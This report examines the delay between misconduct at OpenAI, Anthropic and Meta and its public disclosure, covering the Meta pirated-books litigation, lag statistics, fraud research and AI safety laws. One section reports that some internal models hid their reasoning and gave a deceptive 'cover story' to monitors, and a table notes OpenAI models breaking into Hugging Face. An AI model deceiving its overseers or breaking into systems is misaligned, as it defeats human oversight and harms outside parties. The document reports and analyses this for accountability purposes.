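Meta got these collections by torrenting, a way of downloading a large file in small pieces from many other users' computers. Torrenting software often uploads pieces to other users too, so Meta may have been distributing pirated books as well as downloading them. Kate Knibbs reports in *Wired* magazine that a forum post quotes an engineer who told a colleague that torrenting from a company laptop "doesn't feel right".

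The best evidence of Zuckerberg's role is an internal memo. A letter to the judge from the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, *Kadrey, et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Pritt, 2025), quotes the memo's description of LibGen as "a dataset we know to be pirated". According to the memo, LibGen was approved for Llama 3 after "a prior escalation to" Zuckerberg. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025) comes from the plaintiffs' reading of such documents. The plaintiffs are probably right, since staff would hardly have gone ahead if he had refused. But the quoted words show only that the question reached him and that approval followed, not what he said.

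### Meta's attempt to keep the filings sealed

Meta handed over the memo on 13 December 2024, about two hours before the discovery deadline, according to Locus (2025). It then asked the court to black out large parts of the briefs that discussed its use of LibGen.

Chhabria called the request "preposterous" in the same court's *Order re Meta's Sealing Requests* (2025), issued on 8 January, and told the parties to file unredacted briefs by the end of the day. He concluded that Meta was trying to avoid bad publicity rather than protect business secrets, citing an employee's warning that media coverage of the company's use of a pirated dataset "may undermine our negotiating position with regulators". The authors' filings also cited an internal email proposing that Meta not disclose its use of LibGen.

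Five days later the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) let the authors add claims about torrenting. Chhabria did not blame them for raising the subject late, because an earlier reference to torrenting in the case had indicated that Meta was not doing it. In February, after the deadline, Meta produced more than 1,300 further documents over three days. It said 827 had been "inadvertently sequestered". That may be true, but probably nobody outside Meta would have seen the documents if the authors had settled at Christmas.

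### Two judges, two answers

Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025, two days after Alsup's decision, finding on the evidence before him that its copying was fair use. He explicitly disagreed with Alsup about the downloads, which he thought had to be judged by their eventual purpose, training.

The facts also differed, because Anthropic had kept books it did not intend to train on, whereas the authors suing Meta had not shown that Meta downloaded books for anything other than training. Chhabria limited his ruling to the 13 authors in the case, who he thought had "made the wrong arguments". They had offered almost no evidence that AI-written books would flood the market and take sales from theirs. He expected training on copyrighted work without permission to be illegal in most cases.

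The authors had also accused Meta of removing copyright notices from LibGen's books to hide its copying. Chhabria rejected that claim in the *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* because he had already found the copying to be fair use. The court therefore did not find the copying or the alleged attempt to hide it unlawful, although Meta had disclosed neither. It has not yet decided whether Meta illegally distributed books by uploading them.

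### New records in 2026

Meta argues against the uploading claim that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use because torrenting was an efficient way to get the data, Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense*. In March 2026 Chhabria harshly criticised the authors' lawyers but let the authors add a claim that Meta had contributed to other people's infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta IP Judge Bashes Boies Schiller, But Lets Authors Amend Suit* (2026). Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors have also asked for permission to appeal the fair use ruling.

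The dispute over uploading has revealed more about what happened inside Meta. James Beldock, testifying on the company's behalf in August 2026, said that Meta had no policy on torrenting until 2025. Excerpts of his testimony became public that October, and PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026) summarizes them. Beldock knew that the leaders of FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, had decided to acquire LibGen, but Meta could not identify the individuals who approved it and did not know how much data it had uploaded.

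Beldock also said that the engineers who ran the torrenting software did not understand its upload settings. But one of them had written a script to stop the software from sharing files once it finished downloading them. That engineer, at least, knew that the software could upload files, but may not have known that it also did so during a download.

On 19 October a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who had approved the downloads. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports that Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it deleted on or about 13 July 2023, six days after the Kadrey suit was filed. Meta's reason for the deletion is not public. The timing looks bad, but the deletion may have had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

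Meta must also tell some of the other plaintiffs now suing it what it did with works it downloaded but never used for training. If it kept them for other purposes, its conduct would look much more like Anthropic's. A hearing on the remaining claims in the Kadrey case is set for 25 February 2027, according to AI Law Wiki.

### From download to disclosure

| Conduct | Start | Time to lawsuit | Time to June 2025 ruling | Time to unsealed documents | Legal position |
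|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic downloads LibGen | June 2021 | 3 years 2 months | 4 years | 4 years 7 months | Fair use defence rejected, then settled |
| Anthropic downloads the Pirate Library Mirror | July 2022 | 2 years 1 month | 2 years 11 months | 3 years 6 months | Fair use defence rejected, then settled |
| Anthropic buys and scans print books | Spring 2024 | A few months | A little over a year | Under 2 years | Fair use |
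| Meta first downloads LibGen | October 2022 | 9 months | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 3 months | Fair use against 13 authors; uploading undecided |
| Meta decides to train on LibGen | Spring 2023 | A few months | Just over 2 years | Under 2 years | Fair use against 13 authors |

The disclosure lag is the shorter of the times to the ruling and to the unsealed documents. The confirmation lag is essentially the same, because the first public accounts already drew on the companies' own records. The LibGen downloads became public about 10 months after the suit against Anthropic and about 18 months after the suit against Meta. Meta did not stop when it was sued. It downloaded Anna's Archive in early 2024, about six months into the Kadrey case, and by January 2025 its internal catalogue listed that collection as approved for training Llama 4.

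## How long the conduct stayed hidden

The conduct at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta stayed hidden for between a few days and about eight years, with a median of 27 months. The true median is probably longer, because this figure leaves out conduct that is still secret.

### The lags side by side

For 26 items, the evidence gives at least a rough date for both the start and the first public report. The table lists them by start date, with the lag between the two dates in months. A plus sign marks a minimum.

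| Conduct | Start | First public report | Confirmation | Disclosure lag | Confirmation lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI bars departing staff from criticising it | 2017 or earlier | May 2024 | May 2024 | 76–88 | 76–88 |
| OpenAI's founders discuss a for-profit | Aug–Sept 2017 | March 2024 | March 2024 | 78 | 78 |
| Brockman's diary entries | Late 2017 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | About 98 | About 98 |
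| OpenAI considers having governments compete to fund it | 2017 or 2018 | June 2024 | None | 66–89 | Unfinished |
| Altman's private offer to resign | 2017–2019 | April 2026 | April 2026 | 84–108 | 84–108 |
| Karnofsky's disputed vote | By March 2019 | April 2026 | None | 85+ | Unfinished |
| OpenAI threatens vested equity | 2019 | May 2024 | May 2024 | 52–62 | 52–62 |
| Microsoft's veto over mergers | June 2019 | April 2026 | None | 82 | Unfinished |
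| Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund | May 2021 | Feb 2024 | Spring 2024 | 33 | About 35 |
| Anthropic downloads LibGen | June 2021 | June 2025 | June 2025 | 48 | 48 |
| Anthropic's severance agreements bar criticism | 2021 to mid-2022 | June 2024 | July 2024 | 24–36 | 24–36 |
| Anthropic downloads the Pirate Library Mirror | July 2022 | June 2025 | June 2025 | 35 | 35 |
| Meta downloads LibGen | Oct 2022 | Jan 2025 | Jan 2025 | 27 | 27 |
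| Unreviewed release in India | Nov 2022 or earlier | June 2024 | Jan 2026 | 18+ | 38+ |
| ChatGPT launched without notice to the board | Nov 2022 | May 2024 | Jan 2026 | 18 | 37 |
| False assurance about GPT-4 features | Dec 2022 | March 2025 | Jan 2026 | 27 | 37 |
| OpenAI keeps the break-in private | Early 2023 | July 2024 | None | 14–18 | Unfinished |
| Meta decides to train on LibGen | Spring 2023 | Jan 2025 | Jan 2025 | About 21 | About 21 |
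| Claim that GPT-4 Turbo needed no approval | 2023 | March 2025 | Nov 2025 | 18–24 | 26–32 |
| OpenAI withholds pledged compute | July–Nov 2023 | May 2024 | None | 6–10.5 | Unfinished |
| Reasons for Altman's firing | Nov 2023 | May 2024 | Nov 2025 | 6 | 24 |
| No written report on the firing | March 2024 | April 2026 | April 2026 | 25 | 25 |
| Anthropic buys and scans print books | Spring 2024 | June 2025 | June 2025 | About 14 | About 14 |
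| OpenAI does not report the Tumbler Ridge account | June 2025 | Feb 2026 | Feb 2026 | 8 | 8 |
| OpenAI misses warnings before the Hugging Face breach | May–June 2026 | Aug 2026 | Aug 2026 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 | Under 1 | Under 1 |

Altman's chip venture is not included because nobody has established whether the conduct occurred or when it began. Some of the items included were lawful, such as Anthropic's book scanning, but leaving out the book scanning does not change the median.

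The median lag is 27 months, calculated from the middle of each range, or from the minimum where there is only a minimum. The mean is higher, at 39 months, because a few items from OpenAI's early years have very long lags.

The 26 items come from only 11 separate matters: OpenAI's exit agreements, Anthropic's exit agreements, the compute pledge, what the board was not told, the explanation of the firing, the founding-period plans, the break-in, Tumbler Ridge, Hugging Face, Anthropic's books and Meta's books. Six items concern what the same few people discussed at OpenAI between 2017 and 2019, and five concern what Altman or his colleagues did not tell the board. Counting each matter once, at the median of its lags, lowers the overall median to 21 months. Using the shortest lag from each matter gives 16 months and using the longest gives 27, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of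 about two years.

### Whether the type of conduct matters

At first sight, how long conduct stayed hidden seems to depend heavily on its type. OpenAI's security and safety incidents, its compute pledge and the launch of ChatGPT all came out within about 18 months. OpenAI's exit agreements, Anthropic's largest book download and the founding-period plans took four to eight years or more to come out.

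But the lags follow the start dates even more closely. Every item that began by 2019 has a lag of more than four years, and no item that began in 2023 or later has a lag much over two. This is because all 26 first reports appeared between February 2024 and August 2026, while the conduct began over a span of more than nine years. Anything OpenAI did in 2017 that was first reported in that period must have a lag of more than six years, whether it was a contract or a conversation.

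Comparing conduct that began at about the same time is fairer. Of the conduct that began between July 2022 and December 2023, the book downloads and Meta's decision to train on them took 21 to 35 months to come out. The matters kept from OpenAI's board took 18 to 27 months, the break-in about 16 months, the compute pledge about 8 months and the reasons for the firing 6 months. The one Anthropic severance agreement with a known date, from mid-2022, took about 24 months.

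So the types of conduct still differ in how long they stayed hidden, but only by a year or two. One plausible reason is that the Superalignment researchers had lost something because of OpenAI's conduct and could point to a public promise, whereas an engineer who used pirated books had no personal grievance. The difference could also be chance, because there are so few cases and the timetable of a single lawsuit set several of the dates.

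### Cases that have not come out yet

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they measure incubation periods, the time from infection to symptoms. They usually find patients only after they fall ill. Someone who caught a disease last week and will develop symptoms in three weeks is not in the data yet, so short incubation periods are overrepresented and the average comes out too low. This problem is called right truncation, and *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from right censoring.

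Five of the 26 items are right-censored, meaning that the cases are known but their lags have not ended, because nobody has confirmed them yet. The other 21 have a median confirmation lag of 35 months. But Charniga and colleagues warn that leaving out censored cases has the same effect as truncation. All five unfinished lags are already longer than 35 months, and including them raises the median to about 37.

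Right truncation is harder to correct because the missing cases are still secret, and nobody knows how many there are, or whether there are any. A made-up example can show how large the effect might be.

### A worked example

Suppose AI companies start 100 hidden practices a year, spread evenly, for six years. Suppose also that each practice has the same chance of coming out on any given day, however long it has stayed hidden, and that the true mean lag before exposure is 5 years. The lags then follow an exponential distribution.

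The chance that a practice has come out within *a* years of its start is 1 − e^(−a/5). That is 18% after one year and 70% after six. Since the practices are anywhere from 0 to 6 years old in equal numbers, the share that has come out so far is the average of this chance over all those ages:

share revealed = 1 − (5/6) × (1 − e^(−6/5)) = 1 − 0.833 × 0.699 ≈ 0.42

So the public knows about 42% of the practices, or roughly 250 of 600.

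The next step is to find the average lag among those 250. A practice with a lag of *x* years can be among them only if it began at least *x* years ago. Of all the practices with a one-year lag, five sixths began early enough. Of those with a five-year lag, only one sixth did. Practices with lags of more than six years make up 30% of the total, and none of them can have come out. Each lag therefore has to be weighted by how common it is and by the share of such cases that are old enough to be visible:

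mean revealed lag = [∫ from 0 to 6 of x × (1/5)e^(−x/5) × (1 − x/6) dx] ÷ 0.418 = 0.683 ÷ 0.418 ≈ 1.6 years

An observer who averaged the known cases would get 1.6 years, about a third of the true figure. The same result can be built up year by year:

| When the practices began | Number | Revealed so far | Mean lag of those revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year ago | 100 | 9 | 0.3 years |
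| 1 to 2 years ago | 100 | 26 | 0.7 years |
| 2 to 3 years ago | 100 | 39 | 1.2 years |
| 3 to 4 years ago | 100 | 50 | 1.6 years |
| 4 to 5 years ago | 100 | 59 | 1.9 years |
| 5 to 6 years ago | 100 | 67 | 2.3 years |
| All | 600 | About 250 | 1.6 years |

Even in the oldest group, the mean lag is less than half the true mean of 5 years, because it leaves out the third of practices that are still secret, which have the longest lags.

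The true mean of 5 years was an assumption, and the revealed cases would look much the same under very different assumptions:

| True mean lag | Share revealed after six years | Mean lag of those revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 68% | 1.2 years |
| 5 years | 42% | 1.6 years |
| 10 years | 25% | 1.8 years |
| 20 years | 14% | 1.9 years |

In this model, the mean time hidden among revealed practices stays below 2 years, a third of the six-year period, however long the true mean is. An observer who found a mean of 1.8 years could hardly tell whether practices stay hidden for 8 years on average or 12.

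The 58% in the example follows from the assumed 5 years, so it does not show how much misconduct at AI companies is still secret. The example also does not show that any is still secret. If no other misconduct had occurred, the known cases would be complete and need no correction.

Its assumptions also fit the real cases badly. The chance of exposure has not been constant, since all 26 first reports fell within two and a half years. AI companies have also grown a lot since 2017, so more conduct has probably begun recently than long ago. Charniga and colleagues describe this effect in growing epidemics, where recent infections dominate the data and make delays look even shorter.

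The usual correction divides the probability of each delay by the probability that a delay would have ended in time for researchers to see it. With an exponential model and a ten-year period, this correction gives very unstable estimates for the AI cases. The 26 items have a mean delay of 39 months, which would imply a true mean of more than 50 years, but counting the same facts as 11 matters gives a mean of 28 months, which would imply a true mean of about 5 years. The safest conclusion is that right truncation makes the observed delays too short by an unknown amount.

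### Why most of the cases come from OpenAI

Twenty of the 26 items concern OpenAI, four concern Anthropic and two concern Meta. This is weak evidence that OpenAI behaves worse than its rivals, because the company also attracts more attention. It makes the best-known AI product, it fired and rehired its chief executive amid worldwide press coverage, and one of its founders sued it. Reporters have more reason to pursue a rumour about OpenAI than the same rumour about a less famous company, and former OpenAI employees have more reason to think someone will listen.

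Anthropic's exit agreements, for example, became public about six weeks after OpenAI's, when such clauses were already news. If OpenAI's contracts had stayed secret, Anthropic's might well have too, and neither company would appear in this part of the table.

Press interest can bias the lags in either direction. It shortens them when reporters are already watching, as with the compute pledge. But it also leads people to report fairly small matters, and to dig up matters from years earlier, which adds long lags. At most companies, a chief executive's informal offer to resign, made in the 2010s, would probably not have interested anyone.

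### What research on fraud can add

The median in the ACFE survey is 12 months, less than half the median for the AI cases. This is partly because the survey measures only the time until a fraud is detected, and victims often keep quiet after that. Organisations referred only 54% of the frauds to law enforcement, and 35% of those that made no referral gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

The survey covers only frauds that were caught. Between July and September 2025, the ACFE asked certified fraud examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The ACFE could use fewer than a quarter of the 10,276 responses. Asking for the largest case probably favours long frauds, since losses grow with time.

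Most employers are much older than OpenAI or Anthropic, so the survey can include a fraud that began 15 years ago. Of the frauds in it, 5% had lasted more than five years. The survey is therefore less likely than the AI cases to miss long frauds merely because too little time has passed, though it still misses any that nobody detects.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, almost three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees. If AI companies are at all similar, a contract that stops employees from talking could delay exposure considerably.

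The closest match to the AI cases is probably financial statement fraud, in which a company's accounts mislead the people who rely on them. It made up only 6% of the cases in the survey and had a median duration of 24 months, close to the 27 months for the AI cases. Since the two durations are measured to different end points, the similarity may be a coincidence.

A survey of caught frauds can't show how many frauds went undetected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated that number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five big American accounting firms. Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. About a fifth of large listed American companies had also used Andersen. They all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for old problems, while journalists and investors searched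 these companies for the next Enron.

The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Two assumptions turn this comparison into an estimate:

- Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. Checks on the years 1998 to 2000 found no sign that they had been.
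- The extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients.

Suppose fraud came to light at 3% of the former Andersen clients and 1% of the other companies. If the true rate was 3% in both groups, ordinary scrutiny caught only one fraud in three.

The real data produced a similar result. The share caught in normal times ranged from 29% for frauds that auditors helped expose to 52% for cases pursued by the US markets regulator. The best estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It combined frauds that auditors helped expose with corrections to published accounts, the two measures that a new auditor was most likely to affect.

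The true share of frauds caught by ordinary detection is probably lower still, because some frauds must have escaped even the new auditors, and other companies also faced more scrutiny after Enron.

Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded, and found no significant difference between the two groups. If the scrutiny had only sped up discoveries that would have happened anyway, fewer frauds should have been left to find among the former Andersen clients. No such shortfall was clear, which suggests that many of the frauds would otherwise have stayed hidden for good. The evidence is not conclusive, because two of the three measures had only about 50 cases each. But if many frauds do stay hidden for good, the worked example is too optimistic, because it assumes that everything comes out eventually.

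Multiplying the AI cases by three and concluding that about 50 more are hidden would be a mistake, because the study covered different kinds of companies and conduct. Its companies were listed on the stock market, with outside auditors, published accounts and shareholders who could sue. OpenAI has never been listed, and Anthropic was still private when its conduct in the table began. Being private might make misconduct at AI companies harder to detect, though intense press interest might make it easier. The study used "fraud" loosely for alleged misrepresentation, and its broadest measure included corrections to accounts where nobody had shown that the misstatement was deliberate. The AI cases range from downloading pirated books to not telling the board about a product launch.

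The AI industry also has no good equivalent of Andersen's collapse. Musk's lawsuit brought similarly sudden scrutiny and exposed things about OpenAI that years of ordinary reporting had missed. But Musk sued OpenAI because he already suspected it, whereas Andersen's other clients came under scrutiny because of what Enron had done. A fair test would need several AI companies whose files were suddenly searched for reasons unrelated to their own conduct, and similar companies whose files were not.

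### A lag that nobody can measure yet

One recent case can't yet go into the table. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe that the most powerful internal models can be safely released. The models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or given a deceptive "cover story" to the people monitoring them.

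Only the first public report has an exact date, because Mills does not say when the tests took place or when employees first raised concerns. The conduct stayed hidden for about two months if the first alarming result came in September 2026, and for more than four months if it came before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The sources may also have been describing many separate tests, each with its own date.

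What conduct was hidden is also unclear. Employees' fears are not misconduct, and the sources' fear that executives would choose profits over safety is a prediction about what executives will do. Neither company had kept the general danger secret. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". If executives withheld particular test results from directors or regulators entitled to them, the lag should start on the day they did so.

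The companies' replies did not settle whether the sources were right about the tests. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. To measure any delay in disclosure, someone would need dated test results and a record of who saw them. These might show that the companies hid the results for a long time, or that they told everyone they had to tell within days.

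## What exposed the conduct, and whether new laws would have done so sooner

Documents produced in lawsuits and insiders who talked to journalists exposed most of the known conduct at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. No regulator was the first to reveal any of it. Newer laws require AI companies to report some safety incidents, but define those incidents so narrowly that the laws would have exposed few of the known cases sooner.

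### Six routes to the public

The table sorts the 26 dated items by the source of the first public report. Some took more than one source to expose. For example, Kokotajlo's refusal to sign drew attention to OpenAI's exit agreements, and leaked documents then proved what the agreements contained.

| Route | Items | What it can prove | Time to publication | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
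| Leaked documents | 2: OpenAI's speech limits and its threat to vested equity | What the company wrote | Weeks after Kokotajlo left | The leaker, if caught |
| Former employees speaking by name | 2: the India release and the idea of having governments compete | What the speaker saw or heard | Weeks after they left | The speaker: equity, references, friendships |
| Former directors | 2: the ChatGPT launch and the reasons for the firing | What the board knew | Six months after they left | The directors: reputation, risk of a defamation suit |
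| Reports without a named insider | 10, including the compute pledge, the break-in and Anthropic's severance agreements | That several people agree | From days to years | The sources, if the company identifies them |
| Lawsuits | 7: the book downloads and scanning, the founders' talks and Brockman's diary | What people wrote at the time | From days to 18 months after the suit | The plaintiff |
| Outside events | 3: Tumbler Ridge and the two Hugging Face items | That something went wrong | Five days to six weeks after the event | The victims |

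Leaked documents combine speed and proof better than anything else on the list. OpenAI confirmed its exit terms within five days of the first article because it could not plausibly deny its own paperwork. Unnamed sources are just as fast, but companies can deny their claims much more easily. Six people told Fortune that the Superalignment team never got the compute OpenAI had pledged, and more than two years later OpenAI still maintains that it is keeping the pledge.

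Speaking out under one's own name can be expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity. It also describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As in Aschenbrenner's case, outsiders can't tell whether the company retaliated. Colleagues can't tell either, and some will stay silent rather than risk retaliation.

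Lawsuits produce excellent evidence even when no employee volunteers it, but they need a plaintiff with a legal claim and enough money to reach discovery. Authors had a claim over pirated books, and Musk had one over his donations. There was no obvious plaintiff to sue over the compute pledge, which is one reason no internal records of the team's chips have become public.

### How this compares with corporate fraud

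In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed smaller companies, foreign companies and weak cases, such as those dismissed by a judge or settled for less than $3 million. Then they read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who had started the chain of events that exposed the alleged fraud.

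The study does not always credit the best-known whistleblower. For Enron, it credits the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the company's whistleblower, because the scandal was already becoming public when she came forward. The study credits a newspaper only if its article does not rely on a particular source. If the article cites an unnamed employee, the employee gets the credit.

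In 152 of the 216 cases, someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, and the media and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed about 10%, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, 7%, and plaintiffs' law firms 3%.

Employees and lawsuits seem to matter far more at AI companies than in the frauds the study examined. By the study's rules, current or former employees probably started five of the 11 separate matters: both companies' exit agreements, the compute pledge, the break-in and Tumbler Ridge. Lawsuits started three: the founding-period plans and the two companies' book downloads. With only 11 matters, the exact shares mean little, but the gap is large. This is because auditors, stock analysts, short sellers and the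 SEC, which together exposed nearly half of the frauds in the study, mostly watch companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange. OpenAI's shares never have, so fewer outsiders have been in a position to catch what its employees don't report.

Money also affected who came forward. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such claims are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for other features of the industries, which makes it less likely that healthcare workers simply find fraud easier to see. Successful claimants in the study collected an average of $46.7 million each.

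At OpenAI, by contrast, employees had financial reasons to stay silent. They stood to lose equity if they refused to sign, and those who signed gave up any reward for reporting to a government agency. A reward scheme would also be hard to apply to many of the AI cases, because a broken safety promise usually doesn't lead to a fine from which to pay the whistleblower.

Of the employees in the study who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their jobs. 45% of employee whistleblowers avoided giving their names. These figures probably understate the danger of speaking up, since people who expected the worst treatment would have kept quiet and so would not be in the sample.

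In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress gave corporate whistleblowers new protection against retaliation, but the study found no evidence that it had any effect. Over the same period, auditors' share of fraud detections rose from 6% to 24%, after a new standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The data cover only about two years under the new rules, which is too short a period to conclude that legal protection doesn't work. Still, the results suggest that giving outside checkers a duty to look for fraud may work better than protecting insiders who report it.

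### Whether one disclosure set off others

Nine of the 26 items were first reported publicly in the seven weeks from 17 May to 4 July 2024, so those nine reports were probably not independent of each other. Vox published OpenAI's exit terms on 17 May, Fortune reported the missed compute pledge on 21 May, and Helen Toner's podcast interview came out on 28 May. The first disclosure may have encouraged the other sources, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

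But the first three disclosures are weak evidence that one led to the next. Fortune's sources still feared for their vested equity when they spoke, even though Altman had promised three days earlier to correct the provision. OpenAI did not promise to release former employees from their non-disparagement agreements until the day after Fortune's article. The resignations of Sutskever and Leike explain the disclosures better, because they gave reporters a reason to call people at OpenAI and the Superalignment team a reason to talk.

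Toner recorded her interview after the outside review of the firing closed in March and weeks before its release, so she can't have been responding to Vox. She had already decided to speak, though the podcast's makers may have picked a good moment to publish.

The case for a chain reaction is stronger for later disclosures. Jacob Hilton was free to criticise OpenAI only because the company released him after the Vox articles. Anthropic began removing similar clauses from its own agreements two weeks after the first article, and had to explain itself publicly a month later. Both disclosures concerned the same kind of contract. There is much less reason to think that the Vox story led to the disclosure of the 2023 break-in, because Aschenbrenner had his own reasons to discuss it after OpenAI fired him.

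### The right-to-warn letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

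The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away equity because of such criticism
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

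The fourth request, which went furthest, would have let employees take confidential information to the press, but only if no adequate anonymous channel existed. Companies had reason to object, since an employee who was wrong about the risk could do serious damage by publishing the evidence. But a company could have avoided most such disclosures by building a channel that its staff trusted.

A month later, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements. They alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up whistleblower awards and get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. An SEC rule bars companies, including private ones, from impeding people who want to report possible violations of securities law. In September 2023, the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for separation agreements that made staff waive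 whistleblower awards.

OpenAI's general release contained a similar waiver, so that part of the complaint looks strong. The allegation about consent is inconsistent with the release Vox obtained, which let former staff give information to agencies. That allegation may have concerned other contracts, since the complaint also covered employment and confidentiality agreements. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. The SEC is not known to have taken any action over the complaint.

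OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024 that describes internal channels, including an anonymous hotline, and forbids retaliation. A written policy makes it easier for an employee to show that the company broke its own rules. But it can't do much about the problem Aschenbrenner described, which is that the people who receive a complaint may also decide whether the person who made it has a future at the company.

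### The laws in December 2026

Three American states have passed similar laws for developers of frontier models (the largest general-purpose AI models). They are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The EU has its own rules, and Congress is considering a bill that deals only with whistleblowers.

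| Law | Status | Deadline for reporting incidents | Whom a protected employee may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No whistleblower section |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 72 hours | As in California, plus the state's emergency agency |
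| EU, AI Act | Rules for large models enforceable since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | The company, regulators and sometimes the public |
| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | None | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues with power to act |

All three states also require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois postpones the framework requirement until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of New York's law would have protected whistleblowers and required outside audits, but the final version omits both, according to MultiState's *New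 York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The duty to report depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is nearly identical in the three states. It covers only four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
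- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

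The whistleblower rules are narrow too. California and Illinois protect a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who downloads books or a lawyer who drafts exit agreements would not normally qualify, though other state laws may protect them. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, but New York is an exception. New York's broader protection makes the gap in its RAISE Act less serious than it looks.

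The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider and includes a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a single death or to serious harm to property, the environment or someone's health. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. EU whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if they reported a breach and nobody acted in time. None of the American laws in the table protects an employee who talks to a newspaper. But a researcher in San Francisco probably could not rely on the EU's rules in a dispute with an American employer.

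### Applying the laws to the cases

Most of the conduct took place before these laws existed. Even if the states' rules had been in force, they might not have applied, because they define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that, which would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 for its strictest rules. The table assumes that all the laws were in force from the start and covered the companies' models.

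| Matter | Closest duty | Would the public have known sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Ban on contracts that stop safety staff from reporting dangers to officials | Probably not |
| Anthropic's severance agreements | The same | Probably not |
| The compute pledge | Ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk | Perhaps, if officials had sued |
| What OpenAI's board was not told | Public report on a new model's release | Perhaps for India, otherwise no |
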